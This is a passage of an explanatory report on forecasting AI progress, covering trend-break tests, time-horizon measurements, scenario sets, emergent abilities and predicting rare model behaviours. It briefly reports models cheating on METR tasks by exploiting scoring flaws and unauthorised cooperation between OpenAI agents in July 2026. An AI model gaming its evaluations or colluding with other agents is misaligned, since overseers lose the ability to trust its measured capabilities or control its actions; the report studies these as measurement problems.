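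Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before it appeared, accepted some of it and disagreed about method. He agreed to drop one argument for the curve after the critic showed that it counted against the curve, and the June 2025 version treated the 10% as uncertain. The team still thinks that time horizons will grow faster than exponentially. It reasons that an AI system that beats people at tasks of every length has no finite time horizon, so the trend must eventually go to infinity. This is a fair argument for some such curve, but it doesn't establish when the trend will depart from an exponential.

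### Model output and the forecaster's own view

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replaced both methods with its *AI Futures Model* in December 2025. The model still begins with METR's trend and a guess about the horizon needed for an *automated coder*, which could replace all the programmers at an AI company. It then allows for slower growth in computation, staff and data, and for AI's help with AI research. Later stages cover the automation of "research taste", or skill in choosing experiments, and then how fast AI improves once people are no longer needed.

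The group publishes all-things-considered forecasts beside the model's output. These are the forecasters' final views, after they have adjusted for whatever they think the model leaves out. Lifland's numbers show the size of his adjustments:

| Forecast | Model's output | Lifland's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder, median (April 2025) | December 2028 | 2030 |
| Automated coder, median (December 2025) | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
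| Automated coder, 90th percentile (December 2025) | 2062 | 2085 |
| AI at least equal to top experts at nearly all mental tasks, median (January 2026) | About mid-2036 | January 2035 |
| Chance of superintelligence within one year of an automated coder | 26% | 30% |
| Chance of superintelligence within three years of an automated coder | 43% | 60% |

He moved his forecast for the automated coder later mainly because the model probably has limitations and mistakes that nobody has found. Another reason was a shortage of training data, which the model doesn't treat separately. He moved his forecasts for the later milestones earlier because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy, all of which could speed up progress. Research might also shift towards ideas that need less computation. He thinks unknown errors alone would point to slower progress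 here too, but he gives the known omissions more weight.

In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland gives similar reasons for adjusting the model's result in April 2025. He thought the model might rest on confused thinking or a poor framework, or might leave out factors, and other methods pointed to later dates. By December he was glad he had made the adjustment, because 2030 looked more accurate than 2028. However, he was judging his old forecast by his newer beliefs, and neither could be confirmed because no automated coder had arrived.

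The adjustment may also have been too small. Lifland had allowed one to two years for unknown errors in the old model. The group says that the new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, mostly because of better modelling rather than new evidence. Lifland made a smaller allowance for unknown errors in the new model because the group had tested it more thoroughly. That is reasonable, although testing is better at finding mistakes in a model's code than factors nobody thought to include.

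Daniel Kokotajlo handled the same problem differently. His intuition was that an automated coder was less than five years away, sooner than the model's estimate. He mostly went with the model anyway, saying that he didn't trust it very much but trusted no other method more. Two people in the group who used the same model therefore left different amounts of room for omissions.

Lifland made the largest allowance in the table, adding 23 years to the 90th percentile but leaving the 10th percentile at mid-2027. Because of his doubts about the model, he mostly added probability to very late dates, and added little to the chance of an early surprise from an unlisted route.

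### If the next advance comes from outside language models

Some researchers think all models of this kind leave out the pathway that matters. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues that large language models won't reach human-level intelligence, because they learn from text and lack a good internal model of the physical world. Steven Byrnes, who studies how the brain learns, expects AGI to come from a more brain-like algorithm that nobody has invented yet. He thinks it could become superhuman quickly and with little computation.

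If either is right, a forecaster could extrapolate the trends for language models perfectly and still learn little about when AGI will come. An early version of the new approach would probably score worse than existing models, so it wouldn't affect the record until it overtook them, just as early planes had no effect on the record for crossing the Atlantic. A smooth trend up to that point is therefore no evidence against a rival approach that is improving faster.

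Doubting that language models can reach a capability doesn't by itself imply a later date for it. Suppose extrapolation gives a 50% chance of reaching the capability by 2032 if language models can reach it at all, and the forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that they can't. If a new approach has a 10% chance of succeeding by 2032 in that case, the overall probability is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10%, or 34%. If the new approach has a 70% chance, the overall probability is 58%, which is higher than the 50% from extrapolation. LeCun's doubts about language models are relevant to the 40%, but a forecaster also needs to estimate how soon an alternative will work, and there is much less evidence about that.

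Kokotajlo is unimpressed by most claims about the limits of current AI, because ten years of progress have overcome one supposed limit after another. He takes more seriously the claims that present models don't keep learning while they work and that they need far more data than people do. But he isn't sure that AI must overcome either limit before it can greatly speed up AI research. The past decade is good evidence that progress won't stop at the next obstacle, but weaker evidence that language models will overcome it.

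### Scenarios and the nearest match

People who build scenario sets also have to choose what to include, but they usually have no parameter that could account for what they leave out. The Forecasting Research Institute gives its expert panel, LEAP, descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asks which will be closest to what happens.

Answers to this question can't show that all three descriptions are wrong, because one of them is always the nearest. Suppose a respondent privately gives slow progress 20%, moderate 35%, rapid 15%, and a future unlike any of them 30%. The question has no option for the last 30%, and if the respondent divides it among the other three in proportion, the answer becomes 29%, 50% and 21%. A respondent certain that the three descriptions cover everything could give the same answer. Offering three choices may also pull people towards an equal split,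 since judged probabilities depend on how a question divides the possibilities.

The same problem arises when panellists judge afterwards which scenario came closest. If by 2030 AI could prove major theorems but still couldn't run a small office without supervision, some panellists would choose "rapid" because of the theorems, others "slow" because of the office, and others "moderate" as a compromise. This would look like ordinary disagreement about speed, when the real problem was that no scenario allowed for these abilities improving at different rates. An option for "none of these is close", or a rating of how well the nearest scenario fits, would at least show that something was missing.

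The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has published five scenarios for advanced AI that differ in how fast AI improves and in how governments and companies behave. In one, progress levels off, while in others states race each other or negotiate. The set covers more kinds of surprise than scenarios that varied only in speed. But five scenarios can't include every combination, and a reader who asks only which one is closest to the real world will always find one, even if none fits well.

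Defenders of scenario sets say that critics who fault them for omissions misunderstand their purpose. A planner uses scenarios to find out where a policy would fail, and doesn't need a complete list or a probability for each entry. A commenter on the Bio Anchors dispute described taking a similar approach in 2015, when his job was to estimate how much carbon fibre the car industry would buy in 2025. Reasonable assumptions gave answers that differed by a factor of more than 1,000, so he refused to publish a number and instead drew a flowchart of possible developments, with advice on how to respond to each.

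Another commenter would rather have forecasts of new kinds of events than better numbers for familiar ones. On this view, someone living before the Industrial Revolution would have gained more from being told which industries would change first than from being told the revolution's exact date.

Scenarios are useful for planning, within limits, because a plan that works in five varied futures will often work in a sixth that puts the same things under strain. A regulator who has prepared for both fast and slow progress is probably ready for something in between. But the number of scenarios matters less than whether they share an assumption. If all five assume that dangerous AI needs an enormous data centre, a policy of watching data centres will work in every scenario but miss a dangerous small model.

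People also read scenarios as predictions, whatever their writers intended. When AI Futures Project published new median dates in the winter of 2025–26, several newspapers compared them with the most likely year in its *AI 2027* scenario instead of with the old medians, and so reported a much longer delay than had occurred. AI Futures Project had to publish its past medians to correct this. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 when the scenario came out and had since moved to the end of 2030.

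## Detecting a break in a trend from monitoring data

A forecaster who extends a trend can keep comparing it with new data and switch to another trend when the old one no longer fits. The hard part is telling a break from ordinary scatter, since every new model falls somewhat above or below the trend line.

### One line or two

The usual test compares how well the data fit a single straight line and two lines that join at a break. The single line has two adjustable numbers, its height and slope, and the joined lines have four, adding a second slope and the date of the break. The joined lines always fit at least as well, since setting their slopes equal gives the single line. They are evidence of a break only if they improve the fit by more than the two extra numbers would be expected to without one.

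Statisticians check this with scores that add a penalty for each adjustable number. Two common ones are:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of adjustable numbers in the fit, n is the number of data points, and L measures how probable the data are under the best version of the fit. Lower scores are better.

Epoch AI tested for a break in the trend of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), using 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. It kept the 17 data points at which the top score rose, tried 5,000 possible break dates, and fitted two joined lines for each date. The best fit put the break at 8 April 2024. The top score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it. The rate increased by 85%, which Epoch AI rounds to 90%.

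| | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| One line | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Two lines | 43.6 | 47.0 |

Fitting two lines instead of one improves the score by about 9 points before any penalty. The penalty for the two extra parameters is 4 points under AIC and 5.7 under BIC with 17 data points, so two lines score better on both. Epoch AI converts the differences into ratios of 13.5 to 1 (AIC) and 5.7 to 1 (BIC) in favour of the break, which is decent but far from overwhelming evidence.

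Epoch AI also drew 2,000 random resamples of the 17 points. Two lines fit better than one in 90% of them on AIC and in about 80% on BIC. In a separate resampling of the whole dataset, the 90% intervals were 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the break date. The index therefore very probably sped up, but the size and date of the change are much less certain.

The test may slightly overstate the evidence for a break. It counts the break date as one adjustable number, although searching through 5,000 dates gives the two lines many chances to fit random variation. Epoch AI also acknowledges that it didn't compare the two lines with a smooth curve that gets steadily steeper.

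### A sudden break or a gradual bend

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight trend shapes, from a single line to a hyperbola, on four metrics. Epoch AI fitted each shape to the earlier data, checked how well it predicted the following six months, then added another data point and repeated the process. This makes a flexible curve less likely to score best just by fitting noise, because noise in the old data doesn't help predict the new.

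The ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across the three, the best predictor was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning line started higher and was two to three times as steep. On any single metric, though, several smooth curves did about as well, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on one growth rate. The choice of curve matters little for a forecast six months ahead, but by 2030 a curve that keeps getting steeper will be far above a straight line.

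In a later analysis, using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and other models by 6. On its fitted lines, reasoning models began nearly five points ahead in September 2024. That lead equals about nine months of progress at the slower rate, far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a discontinuity.

The first analysis put the break in April 2024, with a 90% interval ending in August, but the first reasoning models came out after the interval ended. The jump may explain why the estimate was so early. Because the two lines had to meet, they could only represent a sudden jump by starting to climb before it happened.

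The fourth metric, based on machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that laboratories haven't focused their training on such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. But the three metrics that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, so the acceleration may not extend to other work.

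### Choosing the window

Forecasters often skip the formal test and simply fit a line to recent data. METR (2026), in its January update, gave three doubling times for the 50% time horizon, depending on where the data start. The best model in its table was Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November 2025, with a horizon of 320 minutes. Extending each trend from there gives very different forecasts:

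| Data used | Doubling time | Horizon after one year | After two years | When it reaches 2,000 hours (a working year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours | 70 hours | Mid-2030 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 37 hours | 255 hours | Late 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 93 hours | 1,600 hours | Late 2027 |

The fastest forecast is about five times the slowest after one year and 23 times after two. All three come from the same measurements.

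A long window uses more data, but it averages the old rate with the new one if the trend has broken. A short window follows the new rate but depends on only a few models. METR gives a range of 107 to 161 days for the estimate since 2023 and no range for the one since 2024. Someone who starts the window in 2024 is in effect assuming that the trend broke around then, without testing for a break.

The first version of METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gave a doubling time of seven months but already noted that the trend "may have accelerated in 2024". Forecasters still have to choose between the full trend and the recent one. Using models up to April 2026, the writer Dror Poleg, who tracks METR's results, gives doubling times of about 188 days for the full series and 129 days since 2023.

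### How long a break stays in doubt

Suppose the doubling time falls from seven months to four. After t months the horizon has doubled t/4 times, when on the old trend it would have doubled t/7 times. The lead over the old trend is:

t/4 − t/7 = 3t/28 doublings

The true horizon takes 28/3 months, or a little over nine, to reach twice what the old trend predicts. METR's estimates are uncertain by about a factor of two. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with a range of 170 to 729. A single high reading in the first nine months could therefore easily be measurement error.

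The wait depends on the size of the change and the size of the error:

| Change in doubling time | Error of 1.5 times | Error of 2 times | Error of 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months to 6 | 25 months | 42 months | 84 months |
| 7 months to 4 | 5.5 months | 9 months | 19 months |
| 4 months to 2 | 2.3 months | 4 months | 8 months |

Large changes show up sooner, which helps because they also cause the largest forecast errors. But a forecaster who is still using the seven-month trend nine months after such a change will underestimate the horizon a year ahead by a factor of almost five.

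Several readings above the trend line are better evidence of a break than one. If the old trend still held, three new models would all land above the line about one time in eight. However, METR tests models on the same tasks, so an unusual set of long tasks could raise the results of several recent models together.

Epoch AI publishes a 90% range for the index score of the next record-setting model, which a forecaster could use to detect a break in the trend. For the end of 2026, the range is 166.2 to 176.3, with a central value of 169.9. If progress on the index had doubled in speed in June 2026, when the fitted data end, it would have taken about five months for a typical new record to exceed the range. Even with no change in speed, one record in 20 should exceed it.

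### Signs of another break in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, estimates time horizons for hacking tasks at 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that these time horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the next two models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were well above even the revised trend. AISI considers it too early to say whether they belong to a new, faster trend or are an isolated exception.

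The February estimate was fairly robust, since leaving out any one model only moved it to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The spring results are harder to interpret. AISI's suite has six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest of which takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt. Because the models hardly ever failed, AISI can't find the task length at which they would start to, so it can tell that both beat the trend but not by how much.

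METR has since found signs of a speed-up in internal data it studied at Anthropic from August to October 2026, as summarised in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own benchmark index, the speed-up since October 2025 was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but stressed that this estimate was very uncertain.

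Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

Including unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the data from public models alone could be explained by one jump at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. He thinks the data from unreleased models rule this out. The distinction matters for forecasts because a single jump brings all later dates forward by the same amount, while a faster rate brings more distant dates forward by more.

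Epoch AI's index doesn't clearly show a second break. Scores for reasoning models stay close to one straight line through June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 against a predicted 162.0. Part of Anthropic's acceleration may have come from catching up. In late November 2025 its best model was about three points behind the leader, and by June it had the lead. Over those months Anthropic's best score rose by 12.5 points and the overall record by 9.4. Someone forecasting the whole industry shouldn't assume that every developer sped up as much as Anthropic.

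Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses company data to argue that progress on real work is far slower than the charts suggest. He says OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extension of METR's chart would predict. Four months is a short period for this comparison, because even a horizon that hadn't grown at all would be only one doubling behind a trend that doubles every four months. That gap could be measurement error if OpenAI's data are about as noisy as METR's. His claim about the level of ability is better supported than his claim about its growth, because METR also finds that models do worse on messier tasks.

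*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities kept growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

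### Jumps that come from the test

A trend can appear to break because the test changed. When METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 without any model improving. The new suite lowered the horizons of two old versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new suite is better, and it probably is. It has 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, up from 14, but people had completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions, and the times for the rest are estimates.

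The time-horizon scale can also exaggerate a break. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the time a human needs. He found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks that take a human 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

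The best models crossed that easy stretch of the scale during 2024. In METR's original estimates, the record time horizon rose from about nine minutes at the end of 2023 to 39 minutes a year later, so some of the apparent acceleration may come from the scale. It can't all come from the scale, because the models were well past the easy stretch when the horizon rose from 60 minutes to 320 between February and November 2025, doubling about every 113 days.

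A model can also sometimes cheat, passing a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the work. METR looks for such attempts automatically and by hand. In June 2026 its time-horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating. The highest figure is more than four and a half doublings above the lowest, or about 18 months of progress at one doubling every four months. METR also considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the task suite it was then using, so only the lowest estimate was within range.

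The *harness*, the software that connects a model to a test, can matter just as much. On 3 September 2026 ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view. Plotting the first score one month and the second the next would show a 37-point jump in a model that hadn't changed. ARC Prize uses 62.7% to compare models, which is right for a trend, but 99.9% may be the better guide to what Astra can do with good software around it.

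When METR changed its testing software, it sensibly ran some models under both the old and new systems. On the old tasks, the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes, and GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes. On the new tasks, the estimates for the three models it tried hardly changed.

Keeping the test fixed can also hide some progress. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that models process, so that it can compare new models with old ones. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. But newer models benefit most from a higher limit, and AISI allows up to 100 million tokens in its simulated attacks on company networks. If the next advance comes from models that make better use of very long attempts, results under the 2.5 million limit will understate it.

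### Monitoring for discontinuities

Sarma and colleagues argue that annual assessments will be too slow if very capable AI arrives in the late 2020s. They want governments and research groups to follow many indicators in real time, with systems that "detect discontinuities rather than just extrapolate trends". The indicators they suggest include time horizons, scores on private benchmarks, and researchers' own accounts of how much AI helps them. They also want planners to decide in advance which observations would make them reconsider, such as an AI system completing a software project of several weeks on its own, or AI automating more than half of AI research.

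Setting triggers in advance is a good idea because it stops people from explaining away each surprise. But the tests have to be able to measure capability at the level of the trigger. A trigger set at two-week projects, for example, would require measuring tasks of about 80 hours, five times the longest horizon that METR trusted its January suite to measure.

More frequent checks help less than they seem to. In the seven-to-four-month example, the nine-month wait comes from measurement error, so a forecaster who checked the same tests every week would still have to wait. Reducing the error from a factor of two to a factor of 1.5 would shorten the wait to five and a half months. Funding longer tasks and more timed human attempts may therefore help more than funding faster reporting.

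Following many indicators also produces false alarms. If 20 unrelated series each have a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given year, there will be at least one in 64% of years. Waiting for three in the same year reduces this to about 8%, but AI benchmarks are closely related, so one shared flaw could set off several alarms together. Sarma and colleagues recommend comparing several imperfect signals, which works best if their flaws differ. Company revenue and researchers' reports are probably more useful alongside the ECI than another coding benchmark.

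Sarma and colleagues consider AI's contribution to AI research the most important early indicator, and AI laboratories are best placed to measure it. Laboratories may not want to publish numbers that could help competitors or attract regulators, so Sarma and colleagues suggest common standards and agreements to share information. Outsiders can get access to this kind of information, as METR did at Anthropic, but material was deleted from METR's report, so the public may learn little from such access.

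Even a perfect monitor would detect a break only after it had begun, and only in something people had chosen to measure. For example, neither the ECI nor METR's time horizons could have detected the unauthorised cooperation between OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

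## Predicting sudden abilities from experiments on models

Monitoring works for abilities that models already have to some degree. If every model scores zero on a test, forecasters have no trend to extend. Researchers have therefore experimented on existing models to predict when a larger one will gain an ability that the existing ones lack.

### Smooth progress and sudden success

A language model learns to predict the next token in a text. Its average prediction error, called the *loss*, falls very predictably as developers add parameters, data and computation. Researchers call these patterns *scaling laws*. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) mentions some that hold over more than seven orders of magnitude. The same models' skills can improve much less predictably.

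Suppose a Ledger task takes ten steps, and a system finds the planted error only if it gets every step right. If the steps succeed or fail independently, then:

chance of full success = (accuracy per step)¹⁰

| Accuracy per step | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a task has ten independent steps that must all succeed, raising the success rate per step from 50% to 70% barely changes how often the whole task succeeds, while raising it from 80% to 95% lifts full success from 11% to 60%. Someone who tested the 50% system on 100 such tasks would probably see no successes and might conclude that it had made no progress.

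Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, cite results from Ganguli and colleagues on three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of answers right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. If each answer needs three correct digits and the errors are independent, those scores correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% accuracy per digit. The jump to 80% also looks sudden partly because the last model was more than 13 times the size of the one before it, with none in between.

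### The claim of emergent abilities, and the reply

Wei and colleagues called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. They collected dozens of examples. GPT-3's arithmetic scores rose sharply above chance at 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA's did at 68 billion. Berti and colleagues count 137 abilities on the full list.

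Forecasters can wrongly conclude that models need a new design to gain an ability. This happened with Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example, and its developers suspected that its basic design was the cause. They suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance without that change.

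Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that harsh scoring creates most of these jumps. Exact-match scoring gives no credit for an answer with one wrong digit, which produces the same pattern as the ten-step task. Multiple-choice scoring has a similar effect. If a model assigns 35% probability to a wrong option, it scores zero whether it assigns 10% or 34% to the right one, but gets full marks at 36%.

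They tested this in several ways:

- They rescored the GPT-3 family's arithmetic by how many tokens were wrong, and the sharp rise became a smooth one.
- They gave the smaller models many more problems and found that all of them scored above chance, even on exact match.
- They looked at the jumps other researchers had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. More than 92% appeared under just two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade.
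- They produced sudden "abilities" in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh metric on purpose.

Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual gains. They also found that loss improved on six BIG-Bench tasks at model sizes where the usual scores were still flat. But knowing this didn't let them predict at what size those scores would rise.

Berti and colleagues think Schaeffer's group went too far. They argue that counting wrong tokens is an odd way to grade arithmetic, since answering 2724 instead of 9724 may be only one token off but misses by 7,000. They also point out that some of the curves look smooth because they are plotted on a logarithmic scale, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look modest. This objection matters more to users, who will experience that rise as sudden, than to forecasters, who can still extrapolate from the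 small non-zero scores of weaker models.

### Jumps that remain under smoother metrics

Later experiments found sudden jumps even with continuous metrics. According to Berti and colleagues, Du and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and scored them on two exam benchmarks by the probability each model gave to the right answer. Performance still stayed flat and then rose abruptly once the loss fell below a certain level.

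In 2025 Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into a large body of web text. The model began to learn the biographies only when their share of the text passed a critical level. Below that level, it memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. A similar threshold appeared as the models got larger, and both thresholds showed up in the loss, which is not scored pass or fail. The researchers attribute the thresholds to a model's limited capacity, which training allocates where it reduces the loss most. A larger model has capacity left over for the biographies.

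*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer, the usual design for language models, can solve at a given difficulty only if it has enough layers. This proves that a real threshold can exist, but it doesn't show how many useful skills have one.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that fits neither side of the dispute. Developers start training from random numbers and usually train only one model of each size. Zhao's group trained hundreds of small models at each size, changing only the random start. They taught the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Around the sizes where the ability emerged, the results formed two clusters, with models that had mostly learned to handle longer numbers in one and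 models that had mostly failed in the other. As size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of models that succeeded grew fairly gradually.

The group then reset the top layer of a small public language model 80 times and retrained it on a mix of news and exam questions. With 5% exam questions, nearly all the models scored close to zero. With 10% they split into two clusters, and with more than 20% they all scored at about chance level or better. The two clusters remained when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy. The test is limited because much of the split was between models that had learned the answer format and models that hadn't. Nobody has repeated the largest training runs often enough to see whether they vary in the same way.

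If training runs for models of the same size differ in whether they learn a skill, a forecaster should predict the chance that a run succeeds as well as the score it would get. Suppose 30% of runs at a given size learn some skill, and five companies each train one model of that size. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one company's model learns the skill is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, although any particular company will probably fail.

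Evidence from public models seems to point the other way. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang (2025) analysed scores for 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of the twelve. But these models differ in design and training data. If each model family jumps at a different size, the average across families will rise gradually, so this result is compatible with sudden jumps in individual families.

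Harsh scoring probably explains many of the original examples of sudden abilities, but forecasters can't assume that a smoother metric will always warn them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists further checks to make before calling a jump real, such as separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the prompts, and looking inside the network for a quantity that changes before the score does.

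### Using fine-tuning to bring the jump forward

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to predict a jump using only models from before it. *Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further on examples of one task. They found that a fine-tuned model gains the ability at a higher loss, when it is still weaker overall, and that more examples bring the jump forward further. Their method has four steps:

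1. Take saved copies of a small model from different points in its training, none of which can do the task.
2. Fine-tune each copy on different numbers of examples, D, and find the loss at which the ability appears for each D.
3. Fit a curve to these results: loss at the jump = k × (log D)^α + C, where k, α and C are constants.
4. Extend the curve down to the handful of examples that a user would put in an ordinary prompt.

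They fitted the curve using copies of a model with 3 billion parameters, and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. The predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true value on all four benchmarks. They then removed the more advanced copies to see how early they could have made a successful prediction. The last two columns convert that lead into time, assuming that training computation grows 3.6-fold a year, or 10.7-fold when better algorithms are included. Both rates come from the dispute over Biological Anchors.

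| Benchmark | Extra computation at the jump | Warning at 3.6-fold a year | Warning at 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times | 14 months | 7 months |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times | 13 months | 7 months |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3 times | 8 months | 4 months |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times | 6 months | 3 months |

A few months could be enough time to prepare a safety test, but not to pass a law. Predictions from still weaker copies failed, and on GSM8K one failure came between two successes, probably because of noise. Snell's group also already knew where the jumps were when it tested the method, and it compared different curves on the same four benchmarks, so the method may do worse on a new benchmark.

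The researchers made one real forecast, for a hard programming benchmark called APPS. The largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of the problems. They predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, if Meta trained larger models on the same data. They had no larger LLaMA 2 model to test this. Going from 70 to 325 billion parameters would lower the loss by only about 0.15, so an error of 0.1 in loss, which counted as a success in the main experiment, could mean a large error in model size near the frontier.

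Loss can also be a misleading measure. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment in which Elhady and colleagues (2025) gave two copies of a language model further training in Basque, one with some English mixed in. The two ended up almost equally good at predicting Basque text. Yet the copy trained with English gained eight points on a set of tests between training steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the other never made a similar gain.

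### Scaling laws and finer scores

Forecasting is much easier once models have started to succeed at a task. Snell and colleagues say that OpenAI predicted performance at 1,000 times the computation for abilities that smaller models already showed to some extent. They also mention that Ruan and colleagues (2024) fit scaling laws using correlations between many families of public models. Pooling models gives forecasters more data without new training, but it has limits for the largest models. In Sun and Wang's analysis, gains on the harder benchmarks became unpredictable beyond roughly 84 billion parameters, and scores on three of them fell.

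Finer scoring can extend these methods to abilities that seem absent. One way is to use a bigger test, since a system that succeeds once in 1,000 tries needs about 3,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of at least one success. Another way is to score each step. If accuracy per step on the ten-step Ledger task has risen from 50% to 60% to 70% over three generations of models, a forecaster can guess 80% for the next generation and 90% for the one after, and so predict that they will complete the whole task 11% and then 35% of the time. This method requires knowing the steps, which nobody can list in advance for something like proving a new theorem.

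Sorting questions by difficulty may also reveal progress. Wu and Lo (2024) found that as models grew, scores on hard questions fell and then rose, while scores on easy questions rose, dipped and rose again. The two patterns cancelled out, so the overall score looked flat until both were rising. Fitting separate curves to easy and hard questions predicted the later rise better than fitting one S-shaped curve to everything. However, Berti and colleagues note that the method uses past results to decide which questions are hard and where the threshold is, which may make it less useful for a new task. Wu and Lo tested mainly multiple-choice questions.

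### Behaviour too rare to show up in a test

A model can also do something so rarely that a test misses it, even though it will happen often once millions of people use the model. If the chance is 1 in 100,000 for each query, a test of 1,000 queries has a 1% chance of catching it. Over 100,000 queries, the chance of at least one case is 63%.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict rare unwanted behaviors from the test queries that come closest to causing them. They estimate the probability p that the model will respond to each query in the unwanted way, even if it hasn't done so yet, and base their predictions on the ten highest values. In theory, and often in their data, −log p for the query with the highest p shrinks by a constant factor every time the number of queries grows tenfold.

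Here is an invented case in which that factor is one half:

| Number of queries | −ln p for the most dangerous one | p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | 3% |
| 100,000 | 1.7 | 18% |

A developer who tested 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly see nothing wrong. By measuring p, the developer could predict that one query among 100,000 would cause the behaviour about one time in six.

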